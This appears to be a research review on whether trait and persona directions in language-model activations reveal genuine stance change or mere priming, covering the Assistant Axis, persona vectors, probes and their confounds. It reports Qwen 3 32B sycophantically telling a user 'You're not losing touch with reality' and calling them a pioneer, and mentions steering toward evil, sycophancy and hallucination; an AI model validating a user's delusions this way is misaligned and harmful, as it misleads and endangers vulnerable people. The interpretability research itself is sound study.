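# Trait and persona directions in model activations as evidence of stance change rather than surface priming

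## Stance change, surface priming and what activations could add

The positions a large language model expresses can shift within a single conversation. When a user argues with the model, flatters it or draws it into a role, it may end up asserting what it denied at the start. Researchers can study these shifts in the text the model produces. If they have access to the model's weights, they can also study its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Several research groups now measure activations along learned directions that represent traits, values or truth, to investigate whether a model represents its new position internally or only echoes the conversation.

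A stance here is a position, value or trait that a model expresses and that would also guide its answers to questions other than the one just discussed. Surface priming is a change in output that comes from recent words, tone or examples in the context, without a general change of position. The context is all the text the model receives before it replies.

### One conversation, five explanations

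*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation between Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and a simulated user who comes to believe they are developing a new theory of machine consciousness. Early on, Qwen hedged, replying "I am not aware in the way you are" while adding that it was not just matching patterns. The user rejected the hedge and claimed to feel that something else was happening. Later the user mentioned relatives who were worried about them, and Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real". It went on to call the user a pioneer.

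If the model has changed its stance, it should also answer differently from a fresh copy on matters the conversation never touched, such as whether some other program has experiences, or what to advise a friend with a similar theory.

Priming is a simpler explanation. The user's messages were full of talk about consciousness, which makes similar talk more likely in the reply. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested a narrow version of this idea. They had models read long political texts, then blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey topic. Grok 4 changed its stated position in 90.0% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and in 83.3% to 90.0% of cases when between 10 and 200 sentences were blanked out. The sentences directly about a topic therefore explain little of Grok 4's shift, at least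 on the three texts and ten topics tested. The texts' overall framing could still have primed it, and Geng and colleagues attribute the shift to that framing.

The model's own earlier replies are also in the context, and it may copy them. Once Qwen had conceded a little, a reply consistent with the concession became more probable. Copying should slow the first move away from a position and then entrench the new one, whereas compliance with the user encourages that first move. Qwen's user responded to each hedge with dissatisfaction, and a model whose training rewarded human approval may give the answer the user wants. Lu and colleagues read the Qwen case roughly this way, as sycophantic reinforcement of the user's beliefs. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, tests copying against compliance. The model first answers a question without pressure.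 A second message then presses it to reconsider while its written answer and reasoning remain visible. The study counts only questions that the model first answered correctly, so dropping the answer is always a change for the worse.

Finally, the model may be playing a part. Shanahan and Singler (2024), in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character and refining the role as the conversation proceeds. In one of their examples, a whispered opening line and a request for a story were enough to get Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to discuss its own consciousness. On this account, Qwen moved from one familiar character, the cautious assistant, to another, the awakening machine of science fiction, without having to change any opinion about consciousness.

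These explanations can be true together, and they predict much the same transcript. That is the main reason for looking inside the model.

### Tokens, layers, directions and projections

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through a stack of layers, 64 of them in Qwen 3 32B. At each token it maintains a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and every layer adds its result to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream, and most studies of traits use activations from it.

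A direction is another vector in the same space. Researchers usually obtain one by comparing activations from two kinds of response. Lu and colleagues, for example, subtracted the average activation of many role-played characters from the average of the model's default behaviour, and called the result the Assistant Axis. The projection of an activation *a* on a direction *v* is the length of the component of *a* that lies along *v*:

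$$s = \frac{\langle a, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the inner product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses the inner product alone, with activations from layer 20 averaged over the tokens of a response. Omitting the division rescales every reading on a given direction by the same factor, so it doesn't affect comparisons between turns.

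Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the direction for assistant-like behaviour is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. At the first turn the activation is (2, 1), so its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Several turns later the activation is (1, 0.5) and the projection has dropped to 1.0. Another conversation might have produced (3, −1), whose projection is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. These two later activations have the same projection, even though they are 2.5 units apart and could lead to quite different replies.

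A real projection discards far more. On ordinary assistant responses, the main dimensions along which Lu and colleagues' characters differed accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. The rest probably reflects the response's content and syntax.

In the conversation about consciousness, Qwen's projection on the Assistant Axis fell as the user pushed and then stayed low. Some change in activations is expected under any of the five explanations, since the model's words also changed and different words come from different activations.

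### Why the distinction has to be functional

A deployed model's weights do not change during a conversation. Shanahan and Singler explain that the model takes the whole preceding conversation as input at each turn and performs no computation between turns. Only the input text differs between the first reply and the fifteenth. Newer products have memory features, but these also work largely by adding text to the context.

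Geng and colleagues write a shift in stated belief as a move from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *x* is a question, *y* an answer, *c* the accumulated context and ∅ an empty context. This notation describes a persuaded model and a primed one equally well. A researcher could ask a person the question again a week later without the transcript, but removing the transcript from a model completely restores its original behaviour, and leaving it in place keeps the earlier words in the input during the test. A criterion based on whether the change is "in the model" or "in the context" will therefore classify every shift as context.

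Context leakage occurs when a measurement picks up the text of the earlier conversation, which is still in the input, instead of a state of the model. For example, a direction that separates mystical dialogue from coding help may register only that the input contains mystical dialogue. The test question can also affect the measurement. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model keeps a secret concept in a guessing game and later answers a question about it. The answer drifts over time, and the experimenters took the drift as a change in the model's belief. The paper points out that the question adds tokens to the input, so it may produce a new state without any earlier belief having changed.

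What remains is to ask what the computed state does. A shift counts as an internal stance change if it has four marks:

- **Abstraction.** The state does not depend on particular wording. It appears when the user makes the same case in other words.
- **Persistence.** It lasts after the conversation has moved to another topic.
- **Breadth.** It extends to questions that the conversation did not discuss.
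- **Causal role.** It helps cause the model's later behaviour.

A shift that lacks all four is priming in the plain sense. Many real cases will probably fall in between.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) gives a similar list of conditions for when a model has internalized a worldview that its developers trained into it. It also requires the view to hold under pressure that brings no new evidence, while the model still accepts legitimate correction. Persistence needs the same qualification, because a position that gives way to a good argument may still have been a stance.

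### What a projection can show alone

A single projection establishes none of the four marks, since it gives only the position of one activation along one line. Repeated projections come closest to showing persistence on their own, because a researcher can keep measuring after the topic changes. Some evidence points against persistence, however. Lu and colleagues predicted where the model's next reply would fall on the Assistant Axis from the text of the latest user message alone, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation. They conclude that the position depends mostly on that message and much less on where the model was before. This looks more like a response to recent words than a position carried forward, but the two are hard to separate because each message was itself a product of the earlier conversation. Even if the projection stayed low after a change of topic, leakage could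 be the explanation, and researchers would need control conditions to rule it out.

A projection can measure abstraction and breadth only if researchers have first written the paraphrases and unrelated questions to test them. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) included unrelated questions in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They placed a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras in the context of Google's Gemma 3 27B, as though the model had taken part in it. The model's accuracy on yes/no questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%. Its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 63.3% on questions about its own identity, but only from 99.0% to 95.0% on general facts. The shift therefore had some breadth, but it affected neighbouring subjects far more than distant ones.

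Projections cannot show that a direction plays a causal role. In another experiment by Lu and colleagues, the projection at the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at the second (*r* between 0.39 and 0.52). The instruction to play a role was in the context at both turns and could have produced both results. The instructions to play an angel and a demon moved the model about equally far from its default, yet the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Testing causation requires an intervention such as steering, in which a researcher replaces the activation *a* with *a* + β*v* while the model runs and observes how the output changes.

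Role-play is hard to classify under this scheme. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports evidence that a direction for preferences tracks whichever character the model is playing. It responds strongly to creative writing in the default assistant, and to writing a phishing email in an evil persona. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) finds that prompted personas leave a model's representation of truth largely unchanged. Under a functional definition, a role that has all four marks is a stance change while the conversation lasts. This seems right, because a user who takes the character's advice is in the same position whether or not the stance is part of a role.

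### Why output alone does not settle the matter

Behavioural tests can look for abstraction, persistence and breadth without access to a model's activations. One reason to examine activations as well is that different behavioural measures can give different results for the same model. In Geng and colleagues' study, GPT-5 changed its stated belief after a debate with another model in 54.7% of cases, and its behaviour, measured by its choice of action, in 40.6%. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour more often than its stated belief, at 40.0% and 24.9%. Neither measure obviously reflects the model's real position, and Geng and colleagues caution that its internal belief may not match either.

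Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Stable Personas*. They instructed each of seven models to be an adult with high, moderate or low symptoms of attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and added a default condition with no persona. Each model then talked with a neutral partner about a typical working day for 18 turns. At turns 6, 12 and 18, it filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself, and three language models scored the conversation so far on the observer's version of the same questionnaire. Scores run from 0 to 36.

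| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observers, turn 6 | Observers, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Default | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.38 | 1.79 |

For high-intensity personas, self-report scores rose by 0.20 points while observers' ratings fell by 3.50. The fall ranged from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 for GPT 5.1. Someone who saw only the self-reports would conclude that the persona had held, even though the observers' ratings suggested it was fading.

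Either conclusion may be wrong. The persona description stayed in the context throughout and names many of the symptoms on the questionnaire, so a model could get steady scores by restating its instructions. Self-reports are also suspect because in the default condition, which had no persona, models rated themselves close to the moderate persona while observers saw almost no symptoms. The observers' ratings have weaknesses too. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversations may have drifted to subjects where symptoms were less likely to show, and that the raters may have averaged over a longer text. Agreement between the raters also fell as the conversations grew, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five psychologists had confirmed the method, but on 20 single narratives rather than long dialogues.

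*Stable Personas* did not measure activations. Projecting activations onto a direction for ADHD-like behaviour at the same three turns would have added a third measure to the questionnaires and observers' ratings. If the projection had fallen along with the observers' ratings, the steady questionnaire scores would look like restated instructions. If it had stayed steady, the decline in ratings would more likely be due to drifting subject matter, although a steady projection could itself be leakage from the persona description at the top of the context.

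## How a trait direction is extracted and what else it can pick up

Researchers would need a trait direction before they could project the ADHD conversations onto it. The usual method comes from "Persona Vectors", a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. It produces a trait direction, called a persona vector, by contrasting responses that show a trait with responses that do not. Several later papers reuse this method with small changes.

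Because the recipe compares two sets of text, the vector captures whatever differs consistently between them. Besides the intended trait, the sets may differ in tone, length, vocabulary, the instructions used to produce them and other traits that tend to accompany the intended one. The projection onto the vector could therefore rise during a conversation without any change of stance.

### From a description to two sets of responses

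Extraction starts with the name of a trait and a short plain-language description. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, made vectors for both ends of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), ten vectors in all. They gave each description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation that tell the model how to behave), forty questions and a scoring rubric. They used half of the questions to extract the vector and the other half to check it.

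The meaning of a trait vector depends on how the prompts describe the trait. Their positive prompt for "consistent" tells the model to prefer conventional approaches and avoid experimental ideas, and their negative prompt tells it to prefer novel approaches and avoid established ones. The resulting vector runs from inventiveness to convention, though someone who saw only the label might expect it to track whether the model contradicts itself. Because the negative prompt describes the opposite of the trait rather than its absence, a model with no leaning either way should have activations somewhere between the two sets.

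The model under study then answers the same questions under both prompts, which removes most of the influence of topic. If both sets contain answers about a lost wallet, the wallet's contribution to the activations should cancel when researchers subtract one set's average activations from the other's.

Subtracting one set of activations from the other does not cancel the system prompts. The model computes every token of its response with the prompt still in its context, so the activations may carry information about the instruction as well as the behaviour, a form of context leakage during extraction. Because the responses in both sets follow an instruction, the subtraction removes obedience in general, but one instruction may be harder to follow than the other. Unlike an instruction to be harmless, an instruction to be cruel goes against a safety-trained model's usual behaviour. The resulting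 direction may therefore include something like compliance with an unusual instruction. If it does, activation along it could rise whenever a user persuaded the model to behave oddly, whatever the behaviour was.

Next, a judge model scores how strongly each response shows the trait, usually from 0 to 100. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also have the judge score coherence, and they keep only responses that pass a threshold on both scores. This filter removes refusals and gibberish, which would otherwise add noise to the averages.

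Judges of this kind seem to rate responses much as people do. Feng and colleagues had three human experts rate 200 responses on a five-point scale, and the experts' average ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of their judge, GPT-4.1-mini. But tone and vocabulary can influence human raters as well as the judge. If nervous answers are full of hesitations and exclamation marks, both may be rating those features along with the nervousness, and their agreement would not reveal it. Filtering also favours responses that display the trait openly over those that express it subtly through the advice they give.

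Filtering can also undo the matching of questions between the two sets. Suppose a model gives cruel answers to only half of the questions when prompted to be cruel, but gives harmless answers to all of them under the opposite prompt. After filtering, the positive set covers only half of the questions, so the subtraction no longer fully cancels the effect of topic. Researchers can avoid this by dropping the same questions from both sets, though this leaves them with fewer responses.

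### Averaging, subtracting and choosing a layer

For each response that remains, researchers average the residual stream over all the response's tokens. They then average over the responses in each set and subtract. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write the vector for a trait *t* at layer ℓ as

$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

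Here *D*⁺ is the set of responses that show the trait, *D*⁻ is the set of responses that do not, and *h*(*x*) is the average activation over the tokens of response *x*.

Averaging removes incidental features, such as one answer's mention of a dog, but keeps any consistent difference between the sets, such as length. Apathetic answers will usually be shorter than engaged ones. The formula weights every response equally regardless of length, but longer responses contain more of the material that comes late in an answer, such as further examples and closing advice. If that material has its own typical activations, part of the "apathy" vector will reflect brevity.

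A trait direction can also pick up writing style. Suppose activations have three coordinates, the first for the trait and the third for style, and the two averages differ by (2, 0, 1.5). The length of this difference is √(4 + 2.25) = 2.5, so the unit direction is (0.8, 0, 0.6). If a later activation shifts by 1 in style alone, its projection onto this direction rises by 0.6. A shift of 0.75 in the trait alone raises the projection by the same amount, so the rise alone doesn't show whether the trait has changed or only the writing style.

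There are two ways to repair this. If the researchers had matched the style of the two sets, the difference would have been (2, 0, 0) and the direction would have ignored style. Alternatively, if they know a unit direction *s* for style, they can subtract the part of *v* that lies along it:

$$v' = v - \langle v, s\rangle\, s$$

With *s* = (0, 0, 1) this also gives (2, 0, 0). In a real model the coordinates aren't labelled, so researchers have to estimate *s* from another contrast, which will have its own impurities. For traits that are largely ways of speaking, such as humour and impoliteness, removing the style component might also leave little to measure.

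The formula gives a separate vector for every layer. Researchers usually steer with each vector and choose the layer whose vector changes the output most. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of the small model Qwen2.5-7B. Layer 20 had the highest average trait score, at 71.4 against 50.5 to 56.9 for the others. The gap was much larger for some traits, such as "careless", whose vector scored 84.4 at layer 20 and 17.5 at layer 25. Zeng and colleagues found that layer 20 was also most often the best layer in Qwen3-8B, but in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it was layer 15.

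Choosing the layer where a vector has the strongest effect on the output suits someone who wants to control a model, but the vector's projection at that layer may not give the purest reading of the trait. A vector that mainly changes tone could also score well if the judge responds to tone.

### How a trained probe differs

A linear probe also gives a direction, but unlike a difference of means, it must be trained. Researchers label each activation, for example 1 if the response shows the trait and 0 if it does not. They then adjust a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* until ⟨*w*, *a*⟩ + *b* predicts the label of an activation *a* as well as possible. Feng and colleagues contrast their vectors with earlier work on personality that trained such classifiers layer by layer.

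The two methods can give quite different directions from the same data. A difference of means depends only on where the centres of the two groups lie, while a probe also takes account of how widely the groups are spread. In the simplest case, where both groups have the same bell-shaped spread, the best probe direction is

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the spread within each group. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to coordinates that vary little within a group.

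Suppose the difference is again (2, 0, 1.5), the coordinates vary independently within each group, and the trait coordinate has a variance of 1. If the style coordinate has a variance of 4, the probe's unit direction is about (0.98, 0, 0.18), which gives style little weight. If the style coordinate has a variance of only 0.25, the direction is about (0.32, 0, 0.95). The probe then mostly detects style, because style predicts the label more reliably than the trait does.

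Responses written under a handful of fixed system prompts may well have a uniform style. A probe trained on them could learn that style instead of the trait, so it is not obviously safer than a difference of means. Testing the probe on new responses to the same prompts would not expose the problem, because those responses would have the same style. Exposing it would require test responses that have either the style or the trait, but not both.

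### The Assistant Axis and persona space

Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive. Each role had five system prompts, and each prompt was paired with the same 240 questions, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work, giving 1,200 responses per role. They did this with three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model's default assistant, using four neutral instructions such as "Respond as yourself" and one run with no system prompt.

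A judge model labelled each response as playing the role fully, somewhat or not at all. For instance, a response that played a robot but still described itself as an AI system would count as "somewhat". Lu and colleagues averaged the "fully" and "somewhat" responses separately and kept each average that included at least ten responses. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model. Ten is a low minimum, because an average of so few responses will reflect a good deal about the particular questions they answered, while other roles may have contributed hundreds of responses.

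Lu and colleagues looked for the main differences between the roles using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Between 4 and 19 such directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, and they call the space these directions span "persona space". The first component was similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. On this component, the default assistant was 3% of the roles' full range away from the consultants' end. On the other leading components, it was well inside the range.

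That result suggested a simpler definition. The Assistant Axis at a given layer is

$$A = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

where the first term is the average activation of the default assistant and *r*₁ to *r*_R are the vectors of the fully played roles. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between *A* and the first component was above 0.71. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Lu and colleagues recommend the subtraction for other models because the first component may not always correspond to the assistant.

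Averaging over so many roles cancels most of what is specific to a pirate or a poet and keeps what all the roles have in common. Every role response followed an instruction to play a character, and none of the default responses did. In these roles, the model probably also tends to speak as someone with a past and strong feelings, in more colourful language than an assistant uses. When Lu and colleagues compared the axis with vectors for 240 traits, the traits furthest from the assistant included "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic". "Dramatic" at least partly describes a writing style, and pushing a model far away from the assistant end often produced mystical, theatrical prose. A falling projection in a long conversation, which Lu and colleagues interpret as persona drift, could therefore partly reflect a change in writing style.

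The axis also depends on the list of roles. If the list had more accountants and fewer ghosts, the average role would shift and the axis would point in a slightly different direction. The agreement between the three models is some evidence for the general pattern, but all three played roles from the same list.

Another result suggests that persona space does not come from assistant training. Lu and colleagues fed responses written by the finished Gemma model to its base version, the model before it was trained to be an assistant, and found almost identical components in both versions. The base model may already distinguish characters in the same way, but both versions processed the same text, which could explain part of the similarity.

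### Traits that come together

Several pairs of Feng and colleagues' ten personality vectors are far from right angles, although the paper describes the vectors as approximately orthogonal, meaning that they lie nearly at right angles and measure separate things. The cosine similarity is +0.601 between "nervous" and "careless", +0.635 between "outgoing" and "careless", +0.751 between "calm" and "dependable", and −0.714 between "calm" and "careless".

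If an activation moves by 1 along the "careless" direction, its projection on the "nervous" direction rises by 0.601. A researcher who tracked only nervousness would therefore see a sizeable increase when the model had only become more careless, and could misread it as nervousness.

Feng and colleagues attribute the overlaps to the training text, which often describes anxious people as inattentive and calm people as reliable. They also argue that the overlaps do little harm in practice. Steering towards nervousness raised the judged nervousness of responses from 13.0 to 96.8 and their carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2, so the increase in carelessness was about 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. That may be acceptable for controlling a model, because the person who adds the vector knows which trait they meant to change, but someone reading a projection can't tell from it alone which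 trait moved.

The overlaps may also arise because the "calm" and "dependable" vectors both point towards the default assistant, while the "nervous" and "careless" vectors point away from it. Without steering, the model scored 96.1 for calm and 93.5 for dependable, but 13.0 for nervous and 2.8 for careless. Lu and colleagues' analysis of 240 traits is consistent with this explanation, since its main component ran from "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" to "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". If this is right, a rise in nervousness and a fall along the Assistant Axis may be two measurements of much the same change.

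Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how raising one trait in a model's behaviour affects others. They raised 24 traits one at a time, using system prompts, in-context examples and two forms of training, and each time scored the model on all the other traits. Although they had removed questions that touched on several traits at once, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target (a median ratio of 0.27).

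This matters for persona vectors because they usually rely on system prompts. Hunter and colleagues found that the side effects of system prompts were very similar in two different models, with a correlation of 0.83. Averaging over more responses would make a vector more precise, but it would not remove side effects this consistent. Hunter and colleagues also say that their data never elicit a single trait cleanly, since ordinary language carries hints about many traits at once.

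Some of this overlap may be part of the trait as people understand it rather than contamination, since traits are correlated in people too. Hunter and colleagues tested this by using correlations in human psychology to predict the side effects of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples). The predictions correlated with the observed effects at 0.32, which leaves most of the pattern unexplained. Some effects contradicted human experience. For example, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and more willing to comply with harmful requests.

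In another experiment, using an earlier version of their data, Hunter and colleagues looked for the same relationships in activations. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, one for each trait, and measured how each copy's average layer-31 activation on 50 neutral prompts had shifted from the original model's. A single shared axis accounted for 52% of the length of these fine-tuning directions. This axis seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. If the shared part is 0.52 times as long as the whole, two directions with nothing else in common would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.27 (0.52 squared). All 276 pairs of directions had positive similarities, from 0.09 to 0.84.

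After Hunter and colleagues removed the shared axis, traits that were opposites in behaviour, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, were still no more opposed in the activations than random pairs (*p* = 0.68). Of six groups of traits they had identified in behaviour, only empathy reappeared as an axis in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found strongly negative similarities between opposite ends of the same dimension, such as "calm" and "nervous". Much of that opposition may come from the way they made the vectors. The negative prompt for "consistent" is practically a positive prompt for "inventive", so swapping the two sets of responses almost turns one vector into the other. Hunter and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model for each trait, so their method left open whether opposite traits would have opposed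 directions. Their result does not apply directly to persona vectors, because it concerns changes from training, measured on prompts that may have given the traits little chance to show. But it does show that researchers cannot assume two traits are opposed in activations just because they are opposites in behaviour.

### Testing whether a feature depends on wording

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, warn that a direction extracted from contrasting prompts may mainly reflect patterns in vocabulary and syntax. To address this, they used 500 pairs of short descriptions for each Big Five trait, written by a language model. Both descriptions in a pair began with the same situation, but one ended with a reaction high in the trait and the other with a reaction low in it. The pairs were spread evenly over six facets of each trait so that no single facet could dominate.

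Zhang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder instead of subtracting averages. This is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few active features from a large inventory, each with its own direction in the residual stream. Working with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they counted how many of the 500 high and 500 low descriptions activated each feature. A feature remained a candidate if the two counts differed by at least 80 and it was active in at least a fifth of the descriptions on one side. From these candidates, they selected the features that changed the model's answers in the expected way when used for steering.

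For the five selected features, they rewrote all the descriptions with different words and sentence structures but kept the situations and the contrast in the trait. The table shows the difference between the high and low counts before and after rewriting.

| Trait | Original descriptions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
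| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

All five features stayed above the threshold of 80, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that they capture the meaning of the traits. The evidence is good for agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion. The neuroticism and openness features seem to depend on both meaning and wording. After rewriting, the neuroticism feature was active in fewer of the neurotic descriptions (252 instead of 322) and in about twice as many of the calm ones (101 instead of 48), which reduced the difference between the two counts by almost half. The openness feature passed the threshold by only 15.

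This is the most direct test of abstraction among these studies, and researchers could run it on a persona vector. However, it provides limited evidence about stance, because the model was processing descriptions of agreeable or neurotic behaviour that another model had written. A feature that recognises agreeableness in any wording may be active because the model is taking an agreeable position or because it is reading about someone who does. A conversation with a persuasive user contains both kinds of text, so context leakage remains possible even if researchers average only over the model's own replies.

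### Traits a model already has, and traits it refuses to show

The recipe assumes that a model can produce both sets of responses and that they differ. To test how often this holds, Zeng and colleagues compiled 53 traits in four areas and tried to make a vector for each in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait natural if responses scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if the unsteered score was below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It was intractable if the unsteered score was below 70 and steering barely changed it, or if they could not get a usable vector.

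| Area | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic tasks | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The general traits for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the table leaves out "evil", for which the model produced no positive responses.

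Natural traits were mostly those that developers want. All nine traits for agentic tasks, in which a model works towards a goal with some independence, were natural in both models. Six of the seven clinician traits that a psychologist had marked as desirable, including empathy and trustworthiness, were also natural in both. None of the ten marked as undesirable was natural. Steering most increased traits that were exaggerated or unwelcome. Hyperbole increased most in both models, and the top five included hallucination in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b.

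When a model already shows a trait by default, the positive prompt elicits little change. The positive average therefore lies close to ordinary behaviour, and the negative prompt supplies most of the contrast in the vector. A projection on the "empathy" vector would then have little room to rise during a conversation. A fall would show that the model was becoming more like its own imitation of a cold clinician, but there may be other ways to lose empathy.

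If a model refuses to express a trait, there may be no positive responses from which to extract a vector. When the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, gpt-oss-20b refused, leaving the positive set empty. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted the vector from a publicly available version of the model that had been fine-tuned to refuse less. Adding this vector to the original model raised its "evil" score to as much as 61.6. The vector is more doubtful as a measure of the trait, because it comes from a different model's activations and may contain other things that the fine-tuning changed. The fine-tuned model's positive responses also varied widely, averaging 55.6 with a standard deviation of 41.0, so many of them can hardly have been evil. Partial refusal could be worse than complete refusal, because any refusals the judge missed would be included in the average and make the vector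 partly a measure of willingness to answer.

The audit has weaknesses that affect its labels more than its general pattern. Its judge was gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models under study. Changing the cutoff for gains from 10 to 5 or 15 relabelled up to ten traits per model. Zeng and colleagues could predict 92.5% of the labels for Qwen3-8B and 88.5% for gpt-oss-20b from a screen based on unsteered scores and refusals, so the labels mostly reflect how the models behave by default. They did not compare their vectors with random vectors of the same length or with vectors from shuffled labels, so some of the gains may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

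### Directions from before the assistant existed

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran controls with random and shuffled vectors. They mainly studied when persona vectors appear during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text and has no assistant character yet. They used 17 published checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of the open model OLMo-3-7B to make vectors for four personas (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous).

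A model at this stage does not follow system prompts, so descriptions of a third person replaced them. For example, the model received a description of a character named Alex who means to cause harm, then continued a story in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. Combining twenty such situations with five phrasings of each description gave 100 texts per persona.

Usable persona vectors could be extracted within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The directions may form even earlier, since the first checkpoints could not produce text coherent enough for the method to work. The personas appeared at different times. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens, while the "humorous" vector had barely any effect by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant. The findings broadly held for a second model, Apertus-8B.

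Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors without a system prompt and from a model not trained to follow instructions, and the vectors still affected an assistant that had been. These results weaken the suspicion that persona vectors measure only obedience to instructions. Something in the model seems to correspond to these personas across very different conditions.

It is less clear what the "evil" direction represents. A checkpoint trained on 0.22% of its training text has presumably learned how passages about malicious characters tend to continue. At that stage, the direction is a feature of a kind of text. It may later influence the assistant's own behavior, as the steering results suggest, but it could still track that kind of text. If the projection rises while a user and a model write a story about a villain, the story could explain the rise without any change in the model's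 values.

The vectors also changed a great deal after they first appeared. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector for the same persona at the end of pretraining. A shift of 1 along the final direction would therefore register as 0.3 on the early one, although both could steer the model. A direction that steers the model is apparently not always precise enough for measurement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared several ways of eliciting a persona from the same model and found that every method gave a working direction, but each brought out different facets of the persona. Two research groups measuring "sycophancy" in the same conversation could therefore get different curves if one used system prompts and the other used stories about Alex. Extracting a direction both ways and comparing the measurements would show how much a result depends on the extraction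 method.

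## Reading a trait direction turn by turn

Projecting a conversation's activations onto a trait direction gives one number per token per layer, or 320,000 numbers for a 5,000-token conversation with the 64-layer Qwen 3 32B. To follow a trait from turn to turn, researchers have to reduce these to one reading per turn. They must decide which tokens to read, at which layer, and what to compare the result with. Each decision affects how much the reading reflects the model's stance rather than the surrounding text.

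### Choosing the tokens

Most studies average activations over the model's response, both to extract a direction and to take readings along it. Lu and colleagues read positions on the Assistant Axis this way. In *Persona Matters*, a study of persona vectors in writing and grading school answers, Wu and Henriksson (2026) computed vectors in three ways: from the average over the prompt, the last token of the prompt, and the average over the response. They used the response average in their experiments.

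Averaging over a response smooths out jumps between tokens, but the model computes each token of a reply with the earlier part of that reply as input. Once Qwen has called itself a ghost in the machine, the activations on the next words will reflect that phrase, whatever led the model to write it. A response average therefore partly measures the reply's own text, so it can't independently confirm what that text appears to show.

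Researchers often collect these averages by running the model over a finished response and recording its activations, as in *Persona Vectors in Games*. *Where is the Mind?* explains that running the same model over the same transcript produces almost the same activations as the original conversation did. But the procedure works equally well on text that a person or another model wrote. If researchers ran Qwen over a conversation full of mystical replies that it hadn't written, its projection on the Assistant Axis would probably still fall.

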